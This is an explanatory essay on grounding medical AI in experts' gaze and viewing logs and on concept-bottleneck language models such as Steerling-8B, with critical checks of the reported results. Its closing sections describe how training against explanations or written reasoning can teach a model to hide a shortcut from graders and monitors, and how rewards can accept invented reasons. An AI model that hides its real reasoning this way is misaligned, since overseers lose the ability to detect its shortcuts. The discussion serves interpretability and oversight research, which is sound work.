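Concept bottleneck models and explanation penalties usually need experts to label concepts or mark evidence, which takes them away from their normal work. Labels and marks also don't easily capture what experts know but rarely put into words, such as which part of a slide to enlarge first. But software can record how a radiologist's eyes move over a scan, or how a pathologist pans and zooms across a slide, during an ordinary reading, and developers can train a model on the recordings.

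### Gaze as a map and gaze as a number

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, many times a second. The simplest way to use the recording is to add up the time spent on each part of the image. If a radiologist spends six of twelve seconds on the top of one lung, that region gets a value of 0.5. The resulting heat map can replace a hand-drawn rationale. Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) used gaze this way in *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, penalising a network when the regions that influenced it most differed from the regions the labeller had looked at longest.

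In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021) reduced each gaze recording to a few numbers, including the total viewing time, the number of patches visited, the longest time on one patch and the longest time on a group of neighbouring patches, which they call diffusivity. These numbers leave out where the person looked, but they are still informative because people tend to scan a normal image broadly and linger on an abnormality.

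A simple model of visual search shows when this should work best. Suppose an image has p regions, a fraction s of them are abnormal, and an abnormal region is r times as likely to attract a glance as a normal one. The chance that a glance lands on one particular abnormal region is

(1/p) × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

With 100 regions and an r of 10, the chance is 7.4% if four regions are abnormal but 2.2% if 40 are, so the gaze is more concentrated when the abnormality is small.

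The researchers first tried training without the usual labels. They used a small labelled set to learn how each gaze number is distributed for normal and abnormal images, then combined the numbers to guess the label of every other image. Assuming equal starting odds and independent numbers, if one number is three times as likely for an abnormal image as for a normal one, and another is twice as likely, the odds of an abnormality are 6 to 1. An ordinary network then learned from the guessed labels.

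They also used gaze as a second thing for the network to predict alongside the true label:

total loss = label loss + α × (error in predicting the gaze measure)

The network needs gaze data only during training. The table gives the AUC on three tasks: finding a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, finding any abnormality on a chest X-ray, and finding cancer that has spread to the brain on an MRI scan.

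| Training | Collapsed lung | Any abnormality | Brain metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Labels guessed from gaze | 0.766 | 0.790 | 0.729 |
| Labels, and predicting a gaze measure | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.808 |
| Labels, and the 2019 gaze penalty | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.653 |

Predicting a gaze measure helped a little, but on the second task the gain was well within the margin of error. The 2019 penalty, which is meant to make the network use the regions people looked at, did worse than training on labels alone on all three tasks. Another method based on gaze heat maps also did worse on all three.

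The gains are weak evidence that the networks learned to rely on what the experts looked at. For the second and third tasks, the gaze measure was diffusivity, which does not record where the viewer looked. It may have helped by indicating how obvious each abnormality was. Only the collapsed-lung network learned to predict the region that had drawn most attention, and its attribution maps overlapped the true abnormality 20% more often than those of the network trained on labels alone. The choice of gaze measure also matters a lot. On the brain scans, predicting diffusivity raised the AUC by 0.024 compared with labels alone, but predicting viewing time lowered it by 0.049. The gaze data for the brain scans, where the gain was largest, came from the researchers themselves after a radiologist had trained them.

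A penalty based on heat maps can work better than this. In *Follow My Eye* (2022), matching a network's attribution maps to gaze maps improved classification with all three types of network tested. One test used 400 training images, 100 of them with gaze maps, and the researchers concluded that gaze made the network less likely to memorise them. But Shrestha and colleagues found that random marks on photographs also reduced overfitting. Training with gaze maps shuffled between images would show whether the expert's choice of regions mattered.

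Gaze is also a noisier rationale than a deliberate mark. An expert may look at a region only to rule it out. An expert may also look straight at a tumour and miss it, so a model that imitates every reading would imitate mistakes too. Anikina and colleagues (2025) describe research that uses gaze to detect radiologists' errors, because gaze data record both what they looked at and what they missed. In pathology, *Eye-Tracking, Mouse Tracking, Stimulus Tracking, and Decision-Making Datasets in Digital Pathology* (2025) puts average diagnostic accuracy on whole slides at around 70%. It introduces a dataset with 18.69 hours of recordings, intended partly to explain the errors.

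### Pathologists' eye movements

The Pathology Expertise Acquisition Network (PEAN), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, applies eye tracking to whole-slide images, which are tissue scans that can each contain billions of pixels. According to Northeastern University in China, its researchers recorded pathologists' eye movements on EasyPathology, a slide-reading system they had built. They then transferred what they learned from the recordings to a model that diagnoses slides by itself. The purpose was to avoid expensive hand-drawn outlines.

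PEAN distinguishes five kinds of skin lesion. In one experiment, its developers trained it on eye movements for 30% of the data and on slides and diagnoses alone for the rest. It was right on 93.1% of test slides from the original source and 86.5% of slides from elsewhere. The fully trained version was right on 94 of 100 slides from one further institution and 96 of 100 from another, where the best of eight other models scored 90 and 92. A difference of four slides in 100 could easily be due to chance, though it appeared at both institutions.

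The developers also found that pathologists whose first fixation covered a smaller area were right somewhat more often (a correlation of −0.25), as were those who moved between areas more (0.15). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so most of it must come from other factors, including how the pathologist interprets the tissue.

PEAN relies on an image encoder, a network that turns each piece of tissue into features. In its main outside test, PEAN recognised 40.3% of the melanomas with ResNet50, an encoder originally developed for everyday photographs, and 88.3% with CONCH, an encoder made for pathology. Both versions used gaze data from the same pathologists. A better encoder may also have changed where PEAN looked, but the size of the difference suggests that expert guidance is of limited use to a model that can't interpret the tissue it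 examines.

### From a viewing log to a list of regions

Eye trackers are uncommon in hospitals, but slide viewers can log panning and zooming during ordinary use. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* (2024) uses logs that record the coordinates of the visible rectangle, the magnification and the time. These logs show which part of the slide was on the screen, but not which cells the pathologist was looking at.

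Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology-CoT*, turned such logs into training data for a model that finds cancer in lymph nodes. The name refers to "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Eight pathologists at Stanford Medicine, from trainees to senior specialists, read 137 slides from 25 cases of colorectal cancer. This produced 10.6 hours of recordings, with an average of 257 separate views per slide. A program reduced them in five steps:

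1. It records an "inspect" when the view stays still for more than one second or pans for more than two, and a "peek" when the pathologist quickly zooms in to full resolution.
2. It removes views of very large areas, which pathologists use only for an overview.
3. It merges two boxes if their shared area is more than 80% of the total area they cover.
4. Where a large box contains a smaller, more specific one, it removes the large box.
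5. It rounds the magnification to that of a standard microscope lens, so 12× becomes 10×, and gives the boxes standard sizes.

The third step merges only boxes that overlap heavily. If two square boxes are each 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 9,000 of the 11,000 pixels they cover, or 82%, and the program merges them. With a 20-pixel shift, they share 67% and stay separate.

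The logs do not record why the pathologists looked where they did, so a vision–language model drafted the reasons. For each region, the model received the task, the image at low and high magnification and, where available, a transcript of what the pathologist had said aloud. It explained why an expert would look there and what the tissue showed. Two pathologists from outside the original eight accepted, edited or rejected the drafts. The finished dataset has 5,222 rounds, each a decision to zoom or a description of what the zoom revealed.

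Checking and editing a draft took an average of 16 to 19 seconds per round. Writing the text from scratch took 85 to 106 seconds, including the time the original pathologist spent finding the region. The two reviewers left about 84% and 78% of the drafts unchanged and needed only 10 to 12 seconds to accept one. The text averages 152 words for an "inspect" and 82 for a "peek". Even if those counts cover two rounds, the reviewers had little time to compare each statement with the tissue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the draft may have influenced the reviewer's judgement.

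They then built Pathology-o3, a diagnostic system with two main stages. First, a small object detector proposes boxes on the slide where a pathologist would probably zoom in. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision–language model from Google, then describes each enlarged region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis. The detector learned from 1,521 boxes taken from the logs, but not from the written reasons.

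### High recall and conflicting figures

Wang and colleagues compared Pathology-o3 with several general models, mainly OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which can zoom into an image while it reasons. They used the Stanford slides and 321 slides from Sweden. The detector that read each patient's Stanford slides had not been trained on them. Recall is the share of cancerous slides that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged slides that are cancerous.

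| Slides | Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Pathology-o3 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.4% |
| Stanford | OpenAI o3 | 46.7% | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| Sweden | Pathology-o3 | 62.9% | 97.6% | 69.4% |
| Sweden | OpenAI o3 | 15.5% | 82.9% | 40.2% |

Pathology-o3's three Stanford figures can't all describe the same set of answers, because recall is 100% but accuracy is nine points lower than precision. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. With 100% recall, every mistake is a false alarm, so accuracy is the same fraction with the correctly cleared slides added to both numbers. Adding them can't lower the fraction, so accuracy should be at least as high as precision.

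The Swedish figures also conflict. The recall percentages fit a set with 41 cancerous slides, of which Pathology-o3 found 40 and o3 found 34. For o3, a precision of 15.5% then implies about 185 false alarms, which matches the reported accuracy of 40.2%. For Pathology-o3, the reported precision of 62.9% implies about 24 false alarms and an accuracy of about 92%, but the reported accuracy is 69.4%, which implies about 97 false alarms and a precision of only 29%. Pathology-o3 raised false alarms on 9% of healthy slides if the precision is right, or 35% if the accuracy is right, which matters a lot for a tool that sends slides to a pathologist for a second look.

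*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in 2026. Live Science's report on it, *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, repeats the precision and recall but gives no accuracy, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The high recall is not in dispute, but it means little until the number of false alarms is clear, because a model that flagged every slide would have 100% recall.

The choice of models for comparison also limits the result. By late 2026, o3 was no longer among the strongest models. Wang and colleagues left out specialised slide classifiers, which examine every patch of a slide, because such models work differently and can't easily learn from viewing behaviour. Zhi Huang, who led the study, told Live Science that the aim was to help a general-purpose model navigate a slide, not to beat specialised models, but a hospital choosing between the two types would still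 need to see them compared.

The study did not test the system with working pathologists either. Huang said the next experiment would compare what pathologists catch, and how fast, with and without the system. Mohammad Asadi, a data scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the study, wants trials at several hospitals that also measure the burden of false alarms and whether doctors notice when the system is wrong.

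### Looking in the right place and using what is there

A system like Pathology-o3 can fail by missing the important region or by misreading it. Wang and colleagues' other experiments help distinguish these two failures.

They gave several vision–language models a small overview of the slide, the regions a senior pathologist had viewed, or the regions proposed by the detector. Compared with the overview alone, the detector's regions raised precision by 11.8% and recall by 17.9% on average, and the pathologist's regions raised them by 11.9% and 19.1%. The detector had therefore learned to pick regions that were nearly as useful to these models as the pathologist's.

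However, the models with only an overview had no enlarged images. Cancer cells can be too small to see in an overview, so any enlarged regions might have helped. The experiment needed a fourth condition with the same number of enlarged regions chosen at random, like the random marks that Shrestha and colleagues used.

There is some evidence that the choice of regions matters. When Wang and colleagues let the general models choose their own regions, the choices were scattered and overlapped poorly with the senior pathologist's. The measure of overlap was generous, because it counted a proposed box as a match if it contained a region the pathologist had viewed, however much larger the box was.

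Showing the regions in forward, reverse or shuffled order made little difference to the diagnosis, but showing more of them improved it. The system seems to use the pathologist's path as a set of places rather than a line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that this may be specific to searching for cancer in lymph nodes, because other tasks, such as grading prostate cancer, require a systematic examination.

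Keeping the detector fixed and replacing the vision–language model separates their effects most clearly. Recall was 100% with Gemini or Claude, 77.8% with GPT-4.1 and 58.3% with Qwen. Since the detector was the same, the differences must come from how the models used the images. The mammography prototypes had a similar problem at new hospitals, where the model still matched patches on the breast mass but often misclassified its margin.

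Even a correct diagnosis from a correct region doesn't prove that the model used the cancer cells. It might have used the stain, or predicted "cancer" because the detector proposed many regions. Replacing the cancer cells with healthy tissue from the same slide, while keeping the boxes fixed, would test this more directly.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reason

Pathology-o3's detector chooses a region without giving a reason. A different model later wrote the dataset's explanations of "why zoom here", and reviewers judged whether they were sensible. The explanations are therefore plausible reasons for the original pathologists' choices, but not a record of their thinking. The descriptions of what each region shows have a more direct role, because the system combines them into the diagnosis. A developer could test how much the diagnosis depends on them by changing "clusters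 of atypical cells" to "normal lymphoid tissue" in one description and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

Training can make a model write reasons without making it rely on them. In *Patho-R1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a pathology model on 500,000 written chains of reasoning, partly derived from textbooks. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can't see images, wrote the reasoning from the image captions. The researchers had also tried giving the images to vision–language models, but the results were no better. Rule-based filters and some manual checks removed bad examples.

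The next stage of training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions were multiple choice, and one version of the reward was

0.1 × (correct format) + 0.9 × (correct answer)

The model receives a reward of 1 if both its format and its answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. The format is correct if the reasoning and the answer appear between the right markers. A correctly formatted response therefore receives 1 for the right option even if it describes cells that aren't in the image, and 0 for the wrong option even if it describes the tissue accurately. Another version also rewards a suitable length. Neither version checks whether the reasoning is true or whether it led to the answer. Accurate reasoning may still help the model find the right option, in which case training would favour it indirectly,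 but a shortcut that found the same option would receive the same reward with an invented explanation.

A written reading protocol can set how each intermediate finding is used. AUGUST, a model for diagnosing stomach cancer, answers a series of questions about a slide, and each answer determines the next question. For example, if the first answer is that there is no tumour, a question about malignancy is unnecessary. According to *의사처럼 생각하며 위암 정확히 진단하는 인공지능 개발* (유, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, the researchers trained AUGUST on 6,913 slides of the digestive tract and 27,069 question–answer pairs, about four per slide. AUGUST allows only answers that make clinical sense given the earlier ones.

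This makes the earlier answers matter to the final diagnosis, unlike the order of regions in Pathology-o3. It also carries early mistakes through to the diagnosis. If each of four answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. A pathologist can find the first wrong answer, but the protocol doesn't show which tissue led to each answer, so AUGUST could use a shortcut for the first question and then follow a sensible path.

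The researchers report that AUGUST was more accurate and consistent than leading vision–language models and specialised slide classifiers, a comparison that Wang and colleagues left out. The researchers tested AUGUST on more than 23,000 slides, but this total includes the training slides, on which a model usually does better.

### Measurements on a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A reader can measure much of the evidence on an ECG with a ruler, so a written reason based on it is easier to check than a description of tissue. Each normal heartbeat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as they recover. A cardiologist measures the time between beats, the widths and heights of these waves, and the gaps between them. Beats 0.8 seconds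 apart mean a heart rate of 75 beats per minute. A QRS complex wider than 0.12 seconds suggests the signal is spreading too slowly through the lower chambers.

According to Medical Xpress' *Making AI Speak the Doctor's Language* (2025), doctors hesitate to trust ECG models that give a diagnosis without an explanation. Researchers at the Technion, a university in Israel, are therefore working on models whose explanations agree with medical knowledge. Such explanations are called plausible, but a model could produce them by choosing a diagnosis first and then adding the measurements that textbooks associate with it.

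Suppose a model diagnoses a conduction block and gives a QRS width of 0.15 seconds as its reason. A developer can check the number by measuring the trace. To test whether the model relies on the width, the developer can narrow the QRS complex to 0.09 seconds, leave the rest of the trace unchanged and run the model again. If the model reports the new width but still diagnoses a block, it has measured the trace correctly but based the diagnosis on something else.

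## Language models trained to use readable features, from 2024

A heart trace can be read from a short list of measurements, but a language model may have to write about anything. It builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The right choice can depend on the subject, the grammar, the tone, the spelling convention and a name that appeared ten sentences earlier. Concepts such as "sport" and "business" don't determine whether the next word should be "a" or "the", and nobody could write a list of concepts that determined every such choice.

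Developers who want a concept layer in a model that writes text add unnamed features alongside the named concepts. The unnamed features form a side channel that bypasses those concepts, so the benefit of the concept layer depends on how much of the output still comes from the named concepts.

### Named concepts for reviews and news

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) began with classification, where a fixed list of concepts can be enough. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a smaller model scored how closely each text matched each concept. A language model then learned to predict those scores, and a linear layer predicted the class from them. Accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's on all four datasets.

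One training step makes that result less impressive. ChatGPT had written separate concepts for each class, and the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept's class differed from the text's label. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also leaked the label into the concept scores used in training. For example, a negative review that praises the food gets a zero for "amazing flavors".

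A test on restaurant and shop reviews gives better evidence that the concepts affect the model's decisions. When the researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from the final layer, the model changed its classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about the price, so the concept mostly affected the reviews it should have.

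For text generation, Sun and colleagues added unnamed units beside the concept layer of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). The named concepts were only the classes of each dataset, such as four kinds of news. The model could have encoded everything in the unnamed units and left the concepts unused. To prevent this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the unnamed units, and trained the units to make that classifier's predictions uninformative.

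They then turned one concept up, turned the others off, and checked whether the model wrote about the chosen topic. With four kinds of news, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. With 14 topics from an encyclopedia, the figures were 76% and 21%. The text sometimes became less natural. On the reviews, its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model) was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model. A linear classifier can detect only simple traces of a concept, so the unnamed units may still have contained traces that it missed.

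### A concept list taken from the training text

Four kinds of news are far too few to describe what a general language model writes. The company Guide Labs attempted a much longer list for a model it released in February 2026 and announced in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The full account is Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They made the list in three steps:

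1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and an existing language model wrote tags for each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. This left more than 33,000 concepts, some as broad as machine learning and others as narrow as one technique within it.
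3. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to any passage, and used it to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels are approximate. A language model rated the assigned concepts on new passages from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present, and the average was 2.94. A missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent, because the tagging marked concepts as present but never as absent.

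### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift. A word's lift is its frequency in passages labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all text, so a word that makes up 2% of the labelled text and 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20.

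Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list themselves and rated how clearly its words formed one recognisable idea. They judged the list to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and noise in 17%.

In the second part, eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names had come from:

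| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept list | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

Names chosen by the software did at least as well as names chosen by people, although this part covered only 34 concepts. Both parts tested word lists drawn from labelled text. Neither tested whether the finished model's value for a concept, such as "gradient descent", responds to that concept.

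In a separate test of the model itself, a language model rated how well the names of a sample of concepts matched the words that each concept makes more likely in the output. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This test checks a concept's effect on the output but not what activates it.

### How the output score splits

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens hidden at random in a passage. To write new text, it starts with a block of 64 empty positions and fills them one at a time, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently.

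For each position, the network computes a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model gets the score of a candidate word y by multiplying h by a list of weights for that word, W_y, and adding up the results. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the named concepts. The activation kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly concept i is present, and Kᵢ is a learned list of numbers for that concept. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position. Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

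score of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Here is an example with invented numbers. The model has to complete "The striker scored a late ...", with one named and one unnamed concept active:

| Part | Activation | Points for "goal" | Points for "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: "football match" | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 |
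| Remainder | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 6.5 | 2.3 |

If these were the only two candidates, "goal" would have a probability of 98.5%. Setting only "football match" to zero would change the totals to 2.9 and 3.2 and lower the probability of "goal" to 43%. A user can work this out from the table without running the model again.

The three parts always add up to h, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The sum would be just as exact if someone shuffled all 33,000 names, so its exactness alone is little evidence that the concepts are named correctly. It also means that the last step of the finished model still receives all of h, so the concept layer doesn't limit what reaches the output.

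### Training the concepts to carry the output

The split is useful only if training moves the relevant information into the concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly removed parts of the remainder during training so that the model couldn't depend on it. They also added three terms to the usual loss.

The first trains the named concepts to match the labels. A label covers a whole passage without saying which words express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens:

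1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) ...

If the activations at three hidden tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The second term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out of h. The third term penalises linear relationships between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

To limit leakage, the researchers also replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels all the time at first, about half the time later in the main run, and not at all by the end of a shorter second run. They had to phase out the labels because the model doesn't have them when people use it. But by the end, training the model to predict words well also directly influenced the concept values, as in the joint training of earlier concept bottleneck models.

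After the second run, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the output scores, measured by the size of each part's contribution. In the football example, the same measure gives (3.6 + 2.4) / 6.5, or 92%. It would still be 92% if "football match" contributed 0.1 points and the unnamed concept 5.9. The 87.6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the output comes from named concepts, or how much of it a person can understand.

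People can try to name the unnamed concepts after the model is trained. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that seem to respond to British spelling, typing errors or the word "you" in six languages. A list of topics would miss features like these. But the names are interpretations of a finished model, which is the approach the named layer was meant to replace.

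### Whether the cost grows with the model

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer is a greater disadvantage in larger models. They trained two kinds of language model, one that generates text from left to right and one that uses diffusion, each with and without the layer. For every combination, they used four compute budgets and several model sizes per budget, covering about a thousandfold range.

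They fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × (computation)^b

to the best result at each budget. For the left-to-right models, b was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For the diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. They describe the cost as a small, fixed shift in these exponents that does not grow with scale.

Taken literally, the exponents mean that models with concepts improve faster. A thousand times more computation would multiply the loss of a left-to-right model by 0.66 without concepts and 0.62 with them. Madsen and colleagues don't claim this as a benefit. The concept list is the same length in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models are therefore at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, which makes the curve steeper.

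This is decent evidence that the cost didn't grow over the range they tested. It says less about how large the cost is at 8 billion parameters. Their best curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. To measure the cost directly, they would need an equally large model trained on the same text without the concept layer. The comparison at full size is with other developers' models instead:

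| Model | Average on seven tests | Average on six tests, after training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of these models on average, although the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That matches the first column, where the others average 57.8. In the second column, they average 45.4 and Steerling scores 26% lower. The second version is the one people would talk to, so the 10% figure is too favourable. Most of the other models' scores also come from their developers' reports, which may have used different test procedures.

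The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer, because Steerling also had less computation, different training text and a less common design. For example, part of its weakness in mathematics came from a shortage of mathematical text in the main run, which the second run only partly corrected.

Madsen and colleagues also claim that the models become easier to understand as they grow. Among the smaller models, all four of their measures improved with more computation: how well the concepts matched the labels, how little the named and unnamed parts overlapped, how much of the score came from the concepts, and how well the names fitted the output words. Steerling itself was close to the forecasts on three. On overlap, where lower is better, it scored 1.55, between the forecasts of 0.62 and 2.16 from two different curves. Training it to follow instructions raised the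 overlap to 2.86, higher than either forecast.

### Training a model to respond to a concept

Steering means adding a concept's direction Kᵢ to the network's internal numbers. If the direction influences the text, this should make the model write about that concept. Steering worked poorly at first. Some of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. The researchers thought this was because training had never included such a change.

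They therefore used the concepts themselves as a training signal. In four short phases, the program added a concept's direction at the words that expressed the concept. One loss term rewarded the model for activating that concept, and another for giving high probability to the concept's high-lift words.

A language model scored the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2. The first three rows are for the model after the main training run, and the last is for the model after the second run, which included the steering phases:

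| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, first model | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, second model | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse text. The steering phases don't account for all of the change between the last two rows, because the second run also used different text and settings. In a smaller experiment that changed only the steering phases, they raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but hardly affected how strongly the concept appeared.

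These results show that a concept's direction can produce text about the concept, but not that the model relied on the concept when it wrote about the same subject unaided. To show that, a developer would have to turn the concept off during ordinary writing and see whether the text changes in the way its name suggests, as Sun and colleagues did with "overpriced".

### What happens before the split

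The exact split covers only the last step. A network with billions of parameters computes the activations before that step, and its computation is no easier to follow than that of any other language model.

Suppose a model of this kind completes a hospital note with "pneumonia", and the concept "lung infection" contributes most of the score. The concept may be active because the note mentions a cough and a fever, or because the model is taking a shortcut and responding to the template of a hospital where most patients have pneumonia. The split of the score between concepts would look the same in both cases, so a doctor who saw that "lung infection" led to "pneumonia" would not know whether the model had used the symptoms or the template.

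Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers particular questions and doesn't make the whole model understandable. They also point out that the split would be just as exact if there were leakage, such as a concept named "sports" containing hidden information about gender.

They offer a second tool for tracing an output back to the input words. It uses integrated gradients, with the symbol for a hidden token as the starting point of the line to the real input. The model processed that symbol constantly in training, so it's a better stand-in for a missing word than the blank or random inputs that make many erasure tests hard to interpret. But the points along the line are less natural, because training never included a mixture of a word and that symbol. Hiding the hospital's name and running the model again would be a simpler test of whether the diagnosis depends on the name.

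A third tool finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. The researchers don't claim that those passages caused the output.

Shortly after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where each concept's contribution is part of the score, so changing the contribution changes the score. But the objection is reasonable for the earlier steps, where the network could compute an answer from other evidence and then activate the concepts that usually go with that answer. Similarly, a word selector could classify a review based on the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed".

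The post makes an argument but doesn't test it, and every measurement of Steerling given here comes from its developer, Guide Labs. According to the package page for the first public version, Guide Labs released what people need to run the model but not the training code. Outsiders could therefore switch concepts off and study the effect, but they couldn't use that release to repeat the comparison between models with and without the layer.

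### Rewarding concepts and rewarding written reasons

Madsen and colleagues suggest that later training could reward a model for the concepts it uses as well as for what it writes. For instance, a developer could penalise a medical model whenever a concept for the patient's hospital contributes to a diagnosis. This is another explanation penalty, and it has the same weakness once the explanation becomes the training target.

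In the football example, the penalty could fail if a developer applied it to any use of "football match". Training could reduce that concept's contribution to "goal" from 3.6 to 0 and raise the unnamed concept's contribution from 2.4 to 6.0. The total would still be 6.5, and the model would write the same word for the same reason, but that reason would now be unnamed. The loss term that keeps the named and unnamed parts separate discourages this, but it only detects straight-line relationships.

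To check whether the penalty had worked, the developer would need a test that training hadn't optimised for, such as changing the hospital's name in the note while keeping the symptoms the same.

Developers might also want to reward the readable reasoning that many language models write before an answer. Doing so can make the reasoning less informative, because training then favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, whether or not it led to the answer. Madsen and colleagues note that ordinary training does nothing to make the written reasons match the computation behind the answer. For example, a medical model might write "this hospital has many pneumonia cases, so pneumonia is likely". If a grader marks that sentence down, the model can learn to stop relying on the hospital, or it can learn to stop mentioning it. The second may be much easier when the hospital predicts the diagnosis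 well, and it would remove the sentence that revealed the shortcut.

This is a reason to grade the answer without showing the grader the reasoning, and to keep the reasoning for people and monitoring software to read. Doing so avoids directly pressuring the model to write reasons the grader would accept, but it doesn't make the reasons true. For example, Zhang and colleagues' pathology model could receive its full reward even if it invented its reasons.
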